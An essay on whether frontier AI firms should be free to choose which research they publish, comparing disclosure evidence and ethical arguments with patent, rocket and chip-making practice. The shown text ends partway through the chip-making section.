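# Should frontier AI firms be free to choose what research they publish? A comparison with other technology industries

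## What do frontier AI firms publish, and what do they keep secret?

Frontier AI firms decide for themselves which research to publish, though the law has begun to set limits. Their defenders compare them to rocket and chip makers, which keep their engineering secret, while their critics compare them to drug and chemical makers, which must report what they learn about their products' dangers.

Frontier AI firms train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, and the best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their main products are foundation models, which are large systems that a firm trains on a vast amount of text, images and other data and then adapts to many uses, from chatbots to programming tools. Many of the scientists who do this work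 come from universities, where a career depends on publishing, but at a company the employer decides what they can publish.

Company law generally doesn't require firms to publish their research. A listed company must tell investors about its finances and business risks, but it doesn't have to explain how its product works or what its scientists found unless a law specific to the industry or product requires it. California and the European Union have passed such laws for AI, but most of what frontier firms publish is still voluntary.

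### Ways of publishing, and four kinds of research

AI firms publish their work in several ways. Outside scientists judge a peer-reviewed paper before it appears in a journal or at a conference. Google DeepMind published such a paper in 2021 on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence. A preprint is a paper posted online without waiting for peer review. A technical report looks like a paper but usually describes a single product, and the company alone decides what goes into it. A system card, which some firms call a model card, accompanies a model's release and describes tests of its abilities, risks and safeguards. Much other work appears only in blog posts. A firm can also release a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify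 the model, but the weights alone do not reveal the data or procedure used to produce them.

"Research" here covers at least four kinds of information, and a reason for keeping one secret may not apply to another. *Method information* is knowledge of how to build or improve a system, such as a model's architecture (the arrangement of its computing parts) or the recipe for training it. *Measured capability* is what a model can do, as shown by, for example, its score on a set of programming tasks. *Risk evidence* is findings about what a system does or could do to people, such as how often it gives dangerous instructions under testing or how many users have come to harm. *Discoveries about the world* are things a firm finds using its models, such as a mathematical proof, a protein structure or a weakness in a cipher. Publishing a cipher's weakness may itself help an attacker.

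Some research fits more than one category. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures capability, but outsiders want the result mainly because of the harm such a model might do, so it belongs with risk evidence. AlphaFold2 also spans two categories, because the paper described a method and the protein structures that the system predicts are discoveries.

### From open papers to products first

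In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the architecture most large language models have used since. This was method information that any competitor was free to use, and OpenAI used it in GPT, where the T stands for "transformer". Both companies continued to publish often for some years. Google published several hundred AI studies between 2019 and the spring of 2023, by which time an archive on OpenAI's website listed 161 papers going back to 2016, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

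The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gave AI firms more reason to keep research secret. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report with extensive test scores and a discussion of risks, but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, how the data set was built and the training method. In the report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, emphasized safety in an interview quoted by FOX Business. He called the company's earlier openness "wrong" because he expected AI to one day become too powerful for anyone to give away.

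Google's reasons were more plainly commercial. Its managers suspected that the company's own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the meeting, reported that in early 2023 managers told researchers they could release a paper only after Google had had the chance to use the findings in products. Both changes mainly affected information about methods. OpenAI continued to publish what its models could do, and Google's rule, as the newspaper described it, delayed papers but did not forbid them.

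### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists had described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and code, now had to wait six months, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

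The scientists complained about two practices that need different justifications. One was an embargo on valuable techniques, which delays the release of information about methods and would not be unusual at a chip maker. The other was a reluctance to release unflattering results. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and also work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The usual case for trade secrecy hardly applies to Google's own poor results, because a rival would learn little about how to build a better model just from knowing that Google's Gemini had done badly on a test. The claim about OpenAI is harder to explain by competition alone, since one would expect Google to gain from publicising a competitor's faults.

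DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Outsiders know about the policy only from the accounts of seven witnesses and the company's short statement, neither of which shows how often reviewers stop a paper.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may be wrong, because the six-month embargo reportedly applied to sensitive generative-AI papers, and a tool for predicting protein structures does not compete with chatbots.

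By August 2026 there was some evidence on whether DeepMind's tighter publication rules had affected its staffing. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers through public information, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan reported that DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 its share of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 49%, but by 2025–26 it was only 18.6%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's attractions.

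There is little evidence for the suggested link between the publication rules and the departures. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other causes, including rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, and none of these is an obvious choice for somebody who wants to publish training methods. One former engineer did complain that people who thought they were joining a research laboratory ended up building products. The publication rules are part of that shift from research to products, and Zeki's figures cannot separate their effect from that of the wider shift.

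### What thirteen developers disclosed

Staff accounts each describe a single laboratory, whereas *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 developers. It scores each firm's public record on the same 100 indicators, with one point or none for each. Thirty-four indicators cover how a model is made, including its data, paid human labour, computing power, energy use and cost. Thirty cover the model's design, the tests of its capabilities and risks, and the conditions of its release. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, how the firm handles misuse and whether it protects whistleblowers.

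Seven firms filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's and DeepSeek's, from public documents. Two team members independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each firm could then contest its scores, and this step raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

The average final score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, far ahead of the business-software firm Writer at 72 and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs at 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The French firm Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues infer from this spread that transparency depends mostly on how much priority a company chooses to give it. IBM shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but it is a doubtful model for frontier firms. It put the total cost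 of the model it submitted at about $10 million, and a firm with more valuable methods gives up more by publishing them. IBM also sells to businesses, which want assurances about data and risk before they buy.

The scores for individual areas show a pattern that the overall scores don't, and it matters more than the ranking. The table gives the percentage of indicators that seven large developers satisfied in five areas, as Wan and colleagues scored them.

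| Firm and model | Computing power | Model design | Capabilities | Risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 60 | 57 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 71 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 43 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22 | 75 | 50 | 20 | 29 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44 | 75 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 11 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

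OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about method and a fair amount about risk. The two Chinese firms did roughly the reverse. Both released the weights of the models in the table and described their design, and DeepSeek also disclosed its training hardware and the length of the final training run. Both scored zero for monitoring after release. Meta, which also released its weights, resembles them more than its American rivals. A company called "open" may therefore be open about only one kind of research. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), similarly warns that a firm can give away a model while saying little about its risks and use.

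The Chinese scores call for some caution. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for documents, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may assume Western institutions, and that Chinese firms may answer to their government through other channels. The table describes what the firms disclosed about their flagship models as of May 2025.

The 13 developers were more willing to publish good news about their models than bad. Twelve published tests of capability, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. The researchers think this is because capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk findings may invite lawsuits. The capability scores are also hard to check. Only two firms supplied the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how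 much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. None of the 100 indicators covers discoveries made with the models.

Firms can also publish evidence about risks late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card and still had not published one a week after a spokesperson called it "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for compiling reports from the web, weeks after releasing the product. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI.

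### Has disclosure fallen?

The average score in the Index was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to just under 41 in 2025. Changes to the Index make it hard to tell how much of the drop reflects growing secrecy. The researchers rewrote the questionnaire for 2025, adding 55 new indicators, altering 36 and keeping only nine as they were. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the Index's official page, states that the team also made several indicators harder to satisfy. Four firms entered the Index for the first time, and all four ranked in the bottom half.

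The comparison is slightly clearer when limited to the nine companies that the team scored in both years. Seven of their scores fell, including Meta's from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35, but IBM's and Writer's rose by 31 and 16 points on the same harder test. The best evidence that some firms became more secretive is that they withheld specific facts in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs had put its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) but stopped giving a figure, although its overall score remained among the highest. These firms had once thought this information harmless to share, but it is unclear how much of the 17-point drop such cases explain.

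Wan and colleagues also recorded firms' reasons for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence reason for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged 33 gaps. Google acknowledged 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them. It said details of its training data would help people deliberately corrupt that data (data poisoning). It also argued that figures for computing power could be combined with a model's size and a summary of its data to reconstruct its approach, exposing trade secrets and perhaps security weaknesses. Google attributed the gaps on energy and emissions to a lack of standard methods and the gap on total costs to business confidentiality, and said that some effects after release were hard to measure.

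The argument about combining figures is serious, because a number that is harmless alone may be harmful when combined with two others. But it supports secrecy about methods, and Google's list includes no reason for a firm to withhold the results of a risk test. Security also doesn't always require secrecy. Eight of the 13 firms, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their model weights from theft, and the researchers judged that disclosing this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

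### Effects after release

A more recent review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers only what firms publish about the effects of their models once people are using them. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 providers for the review, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found.

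The review found real improvement in one area: the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. Information about harm is much poorer. Providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the frequency of other misuse and of serious incidents remains unknown. Some firms voluntarily report security incidents, but broader harms to users and society often go unreported. Partnership on AI graded progress in words such as "moderate" and "limited", so its grades can't be compared with the Index scores to show a trend. It also found that firms increasingly share information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws.

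### Counting scientific papers

Scientific papers are easier to count than other disclosures, but they are only part of what firms publish. In a July 2026 bioRxiv preprint, "Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups", Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis searched for papers from 1998 to 2025 in which any of 317 AI unicorns (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) had played the leading role. They found none for 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. In 2025 the whole group led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, about 0.1%.

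The little research that was published came mostly from a few companies. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone accounted for 39.4% of citations and the Chinese facial-recognition firm Megvii for 26.6%. Even at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, the team found only eight researchers with five or more papers. A company's valuation was unrelated to its research output (the correlation was 0.017), so the team concluded that investors almost entirely ignore a scientific record. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, sees a precedent in Theranos, and coined the phrase "stealth research" for its claims. Theranos, a blood-testing company, reached a valuation of $9 billion without a peer-reviewed paper to support its technology, and turned out to be a fraud.

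These figures are weaker evidence about frontier firms than they first appear. The sample excludes Google and Meta, two of the industry's largest publishers, because they are not start-ups. Many of the 166 companies with no recorded publications presumably build applications on other firms' models and have little fundamental research to report. The team also did not count blog posts or technical reports, where frontier firms now release much of their work, so a company could publish a detailed system card with every model and still score zero. Citations accumulate over many years, so much of OpenAI's large share may come from papers it published when it was more open.

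The count does show how little of these companies' work goes through the ordinary scientific process, in which outsiders can repeat a method and test a claim. A technical report may contain the same facts as a paper, but its readers depend on what the company chooses to include. According to Herald Business, the team considers it debatable whether companies have any obligation to publish, and sees protecting proprietary technology as a legitimate business choice.

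## Why might a firm be entitled to decide for itself?

People who want AI firms to decide for themselves what to publish may mean that a firm has no duty to disclose its methods, or they may make the stronger claim that it has no duty to disclose anything, including evidence that its product is dangerous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards for safety research, accepts something like the weaker claim and rejects the stronger one. It asks researchers to disclose their evidence but not the means of building a system, and compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not the steps for making a drug. Drug patents often do describe those steps, so the comparison is imperfect. The proposal also lets a laboratory show sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, or register what it is withholding and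 why, and release it later.

The case for discretion rests on ownership, liberty, incentives and competence. These are separate arguments, and most of them support only the weak claim.

### Ownership

1. A firm that pays for research, and wrongs nobody in doing it, owns the resulting knowledge.
2. An owner may decide whether to share what it owns, unless somebody else has a claim to it.
3. Nobody outside the firm has such a claim by default.
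4. So the firm may keep the knowledge to itself.

Most people accept this reasoning in everyday cases. A restaurant, for example, doesn't owe its recipes to its competitors. But the third premise is much less plausible for evidence of danger. If a landlord pays for a survey that finds a balcony is about to collapse, the landlord owns the survey, but the tenants have a claim to know what it found. Ownership is therefore a good reason for keeping methods secret, but a weak one for keeping risks secret.

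Critics also raise a reciprocity objection to the third premise. They argue that AI firms owe something back because they built their products on published science and public data. OpenAI, for example, built GPT on Google's published transformer. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the objection some support in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), where he called earlier information the main input to invention apart from the inventor's talent. In his example, one researcher discovers that a metal resists heat, which prompts another to test related metals. Arrow wrote that the second inventor is using the first one's discovery and should pay something for it. But he was concerned that inventors earn too little to keep inventing, and he also thought that existing knowledge should ideally be free. Neither point implies that a firm must repay open science by publishing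 its own work.

The usual reply to the objection is that using open work creates no obligation unless its terms require something in return. Scientists who publish a paper know that companies may use it, and they ask for a citation at most. People who want more can demand it, as some open-source software licences do by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to release the modified code on the same terms. A critic can answer that fairness sometimes creates obligations that nobody wrote down. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' cooperation under shared rules owe their own share of the effort. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that nobody can put you under an obligation by giving you a benefit you never asked for. Nozick's argument helps AI firms less than it would help a bystander, because they sought out the papers they used, but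 it is still unclear whether they ever joined a scheme whose rules required them to publish.

The reply works well for scientific papers and less well for training data. Someone who posted a story or a photograph online ten years ago had no reason to set terms for AI training. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers that included questions about the use of training data. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of respondents working in industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers were more likely than the public to want companies to get the creator's explicit permission.

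Firms' own lobbying sharpens the objection. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) asks the US government for copyright rules that let AI developers learn from publicly available material, including scientific papers, without lengthy negotiations with its owners. It also opposes rules that would make developers reveal trade secrets. These positions are consistent, because Google was asking to use material that others had already made public and to keep its own unpublished material private. But anyone who thinks Google would owe something in return for the first request will find the second hard to accept.

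Even if AI firms owe something to the people whose work they used, publishing methods may be the wrong way to compensate them. A novelist whose books helped to train a model gains nothing from a paper on how to train the next one, and would probably prefer money. The argument that firms owe publication in return is strongest for scientists, who can use published methods, and it gives no special reason to disclose risks.

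### Liberty

1. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent.
2. People keep this freedom when they act together through a company.
3. Publishing research is a form of speech.
4. So nobody may force a firm to publish without a strong justification.

This argument covers every kind of research, unlike the ownership argument, but it supports only a presumption, which a good enough reason can defeat. It therefore falls short of the strong claim it seems to support. American courts apply a version of the argument under the First Amendment, and they too allow governments to compel some statements.

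The case for forcing someone to disclose what they know is usually strongest when somebody could get hurt. A person who sells a car knowing that its brakes fail can't claim a right to say nothing. What the government requires people to say also matters. Making a company report a measured failure rate doesn't violate anyone's conscience the way forcing people to profess a belief they don't hold does.

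Another difficulty with the second premise is that people in a company may disagree about whether to speak. The Google DeepMind scientists who complained about the six-month embargo wanted to publish, but their employer's rules stopped them. They had presumably agreed to such rules when they took the job, so the company may have been within its rights. But those rights came from employment contracts, and an appeal to free speech adds little when a company uses such rights to keep its own scientists quiet.

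### Incentive

1. A firm pays for research only if it expects to earn back the cost.
2. It can't earn back the cost if rivals copy the result at once.
3. Compulsory publication helps rivals copy sooner.
4. So compulsory publication leads firms to do less research.

Arrow's essay explains why the second premise is plausible. A firm that sells knowledge soon loses control of it, because the first buyer can reproduce it for almost nothing and resell it. Buyers also can't tell what the knowledge is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. If the firm instead uses the knowledge only in its own products, the products reveal part of it and departing employees take more to their next jobs. Patents and other legal protections help only in part, since it is hard to say where one idea ends and another begins. Research is also risky, and full insurance against failure would weaken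 a firm's motive to succeed. Arrow therefore expected a free market to spend too little on research, especially basic research, whose results are mainly useful for further research.

Whether a firm profits from its research can depend on how quickly rivals copy it. Suppose a firm spends $100 million developing a training method that saves it $20 million a month compared with its rivals. Once they copy the method, competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers. The firm therefore needs five months to break even. If rivals copy the method after three months, it loses $40 million overall, but if they take 18 months, it makes a profit of $260 million.

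Research often fails, so the firm must also recover what it spent on failed projects. If only one such project in three succeeds, the firm spends $300 million for every method that works and needs a 15-month lead to break even.

| Months until rivals copy | Saving from a successful method | Profit if success is certain | Average profit per project if one in three succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60 million | −$40 million | −$80 million |
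| 5 | $100 million | $0 | −$67 million |
| 9 | $180 million | $80 million | −$40 million |
| 18 | $360 million | $260 million | $20 million |

The nine-month row could describe a firm that waits six months to publish, as DeepMind reportedly does with some papers, and whose rivals then need three months to copy the method. Nine months is long enough to make safe projects profitable, but not risky ones. So the incentive argument may justify an embargo in some cases and longer secrecy in others.

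The harm from a disclosure rule also depends on how long the secret would have lasted without it. If rivals would have learned the method after four months, through former employees and clever guesswork, a rule that makes the firm disclose it after three costs the firm only $20 million. Such leaks are likely in AI, where staff often move between rivals.

Secrecy harms everyone else. If a method could save four rivals $20 million a month each, keeping it from them for 18 months instead of three would waste $1.2 billion. Arrow argued that society makes the best use of knowledge when it is free, but that nobody then has a reason to pay for producing it. He added that restricting the flow of information makes later research less efficient, because researchers have less to build on.

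Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't seek profit, should pay for much of the research, not that firms should keep it secret. That was easier to imagine in 1962, when universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research, than it is for frontier AI, where companies pay for the largest projects. Even so, his argument gives only limited support to firms that want to publish nothing.

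He also showed that too much protection from rivals can weaken the incentive to invent. A monopolist that earns $50 million a year and would earn $80 million after an invention gains only $30 million from it. An outside inventor who could license the same invention to a competitive industry might collect the whole $80 million, if the invention cut costs far enough. Frontier AI firms have several strong competitors, so this doesn't yet describe their position well, but it would if secrecy allowed a single firm to pull far ahead.

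The incentive argument supports only the weak claim. Knowing that another firm's model gave dangerous instructions in 4% of tests doesn't help a competitor train a model more cheaply. Publishing that figure may reduce the tested firm's sales, but only because customers have learned something true about the product. Safety research is a partial exception because a new safeguard is a method that rivals can copy.

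### Competence

1. Whoever decides what to publish must judge which results are sound, useful or harmful to release.
2. The firm's own researchers can judge this better than outsiders.
3. The people best able to judge should decide.
4. So the firm should decide.

Giving firms a role in deciding what to publish has some expert support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Of those who answered, 98% agreed that these companies should review research for potential harms before publishing it. But a firm can do this review without having the final say on publication.

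The second premise is often true of methods, because outsiders may not know enough about a training system to see what a paper would give away. It is less reliable for flaws, as computer security experts learned over many decades. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the lesson back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a good military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Software companies used to be hostile to people who reported flaws, but many now pay them because outsiders find mistakes the designers missed.

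Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system's design can make an attacker's job harder, and they don't conclude that companies must reveal everything. They see a problem when a company relies on secrecy as its main defence. Security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw first and the public later. This practice may be harder to apply to AI, because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, while an AI firm may not know how to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model.

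The third premise is the weakest because it ignores motive. A company's accountants know its books best, yet investors still want an outside auditor because the company has reasons to make the figures look good. An AI firm similarly gains from good test results and loses from bad ones. The competence argument therefore supports asking firms for their judgment and giving them time to deal with a flaw, but not leaving them as the only judges of their own products' dangers.

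### Why firms publish without being told to

One reason firms publish despite the value of secrecy is recruitment. Scientists want other scientists to see their work, so a laboratory that lets them publish can attract people who might otherwise stay at a university.

Publishing also makes a firm more credible, because outsiders are more likely to believe a claimed breakthrough if they can repeat the work. Arrow's point about buyers applies here too, since customers and investors can't easily judge the value of something they can't inspect. Firms often compromise, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, by publishing a model's test scores and keeping the training method secret.

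A firm that publishes also gets free help from outside researchers, who find errors, suggest improvements and build tools that work with the published system. Sometimes a firm gives away one product to sell another. The chip maker Nvidia released the code for Megatron, its software for training large language models, and people who use the code have a reason to buy Nvidia's chips.

These benefits explain why firms publish some research even when the law doesn't require it, but firms gain them mostly by publishing good news. A laboratory rarely wins customers by announcing that its model failed a safety test. Some firms publish such results, perhaps because they value a reputation for candour, but far more of the developers in the Transparency Index published capability tests than risk tests.

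### What firms ask governments for

Firms' submissions to governments rely mostly on the incentive argument and on security. In a 2025 response to the US government, Google urged it to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors duplicate products or show adversaries how to bypass a model's safeguards. Google said that overly broad rules, such as those the EU was considering, harm innovation and security "while providing little public benefit". It did not argue that companies have a right to silence. In a British government consultation on copyright, Google (2025) similarly warned that "excessive transparency requirements" could hinder AI development.

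In the United States, Google proposed instead that policymakers encourage model cards and technical reports, which it called "already an industry norm". Google's delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that the norm was not very strong.

OpenAI came closer to the strong claim. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, a newsletter article openly hostile to the company's submission, OpenAI wanted to work with the federal government voluntarily in return for protection from state laws on frontier models. It did not want mandatory tests or safety standards. Anthropic, by contrast, said the government should require developers to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. Both submissions dealt more with testing than with publication, but a firm that doesn't have to test may have little evidence of risk to disclose.

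Google has since accepted more duties. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision. Each frontier developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, and independent auditors would check every year whether the developer had followed it. Google also said it had supported state laws requiring transparency and incident reporting. But it wants the audit reports to go only to the regulator, to protect intellectual property and sensitive security findings.

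This is close to the weak claim, but an audit report that may contain trade secrets also shows whether a company kept its safety promises. Under Google's plan, the public could read the promises but not the auditor's verdict on them. Protecting methods would justify removing technical details from a published report, but would not by itself justify withholding the verdict.

### What researchers think

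In a survey published in 2021, 524 researchers who had presented at leading machine-learning conferences tended to think that openly sharing research should be encouraged but not required. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates ChatGPT and the turn towards secrecy that followed. The survey also concerned what researchers expect of one another, not what the law should demand of a company.

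More recent surveys have not replaced it. O'Donovan and colleagues had about eight times as many respondents, but their paper concentrates on researchers' fears about AI, such as malicious use and misinformation, and doesn't report their views on a duty to publish. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and 77% of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations, so the results may not reflect opinion inside frontier firms.

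In the 2023 survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, most of the 51 specialists agreed that AI companies should publish at least a summary of their internal risk assessments, along with their reasons for accepting any remaining risk. The statement they agreed with made an exception where publication would "unduly reveal proprietary information" or create a significant risk of its own, but it did not specify who should decide when the exception applies. If the firm decides, it keeps much of the discretion that the statement appears to take away.

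## Do other technology companies publish their engineering methods?

Defenders of AI firms argue that if the public accepts that rocket makers need not explain how they build their engines, anyone who wants a stricter rule for AI firms has to point to a relevant difference. This assumes that companies such as rocket and chip makers keep their methods to themselves. They mostly do, although they publish more than the comparison implies, and one famous laboratory taught other companies how to make its best invention.

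### Patent or trade secret?

A company that wants to stop others from copying an invention has two main legal tools, and they pull in opposite directions on disclosure.

To get a patent, a company files an application that explains the invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it. The patent office usually publishes the application 18 months later. An examiner checks that the invention is new, isn't obvious and is something the law allows people to patent, and this often takes two years or more. Once the office grants the patent, the owner can sue anyone in that country who uses the invention without permission, even someone who came up with it independently. The right normally ends 20 years after filing, and then anyone may use the invention for free.

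A trade secret requires no application and has no expiry date. The owner only has to take reasonable steps to protect it, such as limiting who sees it and making employees sign confidentiality agreements. The owner can sue a thief or an employee who breaks such an agreement, but not a competitor who lawfully works out the secret from the product or discovers it independently. Mondaq's *Patents Or Trade Secrets?* warns company boards that once a secret becomes public, its protection is permanently lost.

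Whether a firm patents an invention or keeps it secret often depends on whether it could catch somebody copying it. Suppose a firm designs a better laptop hinge and also finds a cheaper way to harden the steel in it. If a rival copies the hinge, the firm can buy the rival's laptop, open it and use the hinge as evidence in court. But a rival would use the hardening treatment inside its own factory, and the finished steel may look no different. Patenting the treatment would therefore reveal it to every competitor, and the firm would have little chance of proving that any of them used it. The firm would do better to patent the hinge and keep the treatment secret.

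Training methods are more like the steel treatment. A rival can use one inside its own data centre, and the finished model's answers rarely show in what order the model saw its data or which settings its developers chose. Patents are also slow. If a training method stays useful for 18 months, the application becomes public just as the method goes out of date, and the patent is granted later still. The application may also be refused, because US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas and, according to Mondaq, the law is still unsettled on when machine learning counts as one.

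AI firms, too, can lose secrets when their researchers join competitors. California, where several frontier firms are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid this. Researchers who move must leave their documents behind, but they still remember which experiments worked.

Some AI methods are patented. Google applied for a patent on the transformer in 2017, shortly before publishing the architecture, and received it in 2019. Google is not known for suing other companies that build on the transformer. The patent has evidently done little to stop competitors from using the architecture, which may help explain why Google later began delaying papers.

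### SpaceX

In the Wired magazine interview *Elon Musk’s Mission to Mars* (Anderson, 2012), the founder of the rocket company SpaceX said he couldn't reveal much about how its technology differed from that of fifty years earlier. Musk explained that SpaceX had "essentially no patents" because its main long-term competition was in China, where rocket makers would use published patents as a "recipe book".

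His reasoning follows from the fact that an American patent gives its owner no rights over what happens in a Chinese factory. SpaceX could have applied for Chinese patents as well, but enforcing them would have meant proving in a Chinese court what was inside a rocket it couldn't inspect, probably one built by a state-owned company. Applying would certainly have revealed SpaceX's methods and probably given it little protection.

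SpaceX's business also makes secrets easier to keep. It mainly sells launches, so customers hand over their satellites and never get to take an engine apart. An AI firm that offers its model only over the internet is in a similar position, since customers receive the model's answers but not its weights.

Musk then described one of SpaceX's methods anyway. He said other rocket makers cut deep pockets into thick aluminium plates to make a rocket's body, and had to buy perhaps 10 to 20 kilograms of metal for every kilogram that flew. SpaceX added ribs and hoops for stiffness and joined them by stir welding, in which a machine softens the metal without melting it. This reduced the ratio to at most 1.2. When asked why he could talk about it, Musk said nobody else knew how to build a rocket this way.

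If he was right, a company can reveal the general idea of a method without enabling competitors to use it, because they would still have to work out the details. But stir welding itself was already public. TWI, a British research organisation, applied for a patent on it in 1991, and Boeing was using it on the fuel tanks of its Delta rockets by the end of that decade. SpaceX was building on a method that someone else had published while publishing little itself. The criticism that AI firms take from open science without giving back would apply to SpaceX too, although TWI could at least charge for licences.

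Ten years after the Wired interview, Musk told the broadcaster Jay Leno that "Patents are for the weak" and that they only stop others from following, according to UKTN's *Elon Musk is wrong about patents* (2022), a guest article that disagreed with him. He had earlier complained that patents would help others to follow. Both can be true, because a patent stops competitors who respect it but also gives the technical details to any who ignore it. SpaceX has also patented some of its technology, including antenna designs for its Starlink satellite internet service. Anybody can buy a Starlink dish and open it, so the design would be hard to keep secret and copying would be fairly easy to prove.

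Rocket makers are an imperfect precedent because their secrecy is partly required by law. US export rules restrict what they may tell foreigners about their designs, and the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. About 6,500 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Intellectual Property Measures in Context*, a report from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

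### Chip making

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using designs from customers such as Apple and Nvidia. Its main asset is its knowledge of how to manufacture these chips. Making an advanced chip takes months and hundreds of steps. Machines deposit thin films of material on a silicon disc, print patterns on them with light, etch parts away and polish the surface before starting the next layer. Each step has its own settings, such as temperature, gas pressure and timing, and a small change in one may cause a fault that only becomes visible many steps later.

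Engineers measure success by yield, the share of finished chips that work. Raising yield takes many experiments, and a manufacturer's process knowledge is what it learns from them. This includes the final settings and the ones that failed. A competitor without this knowledge would have to spend heavily to rule out the failed settings.

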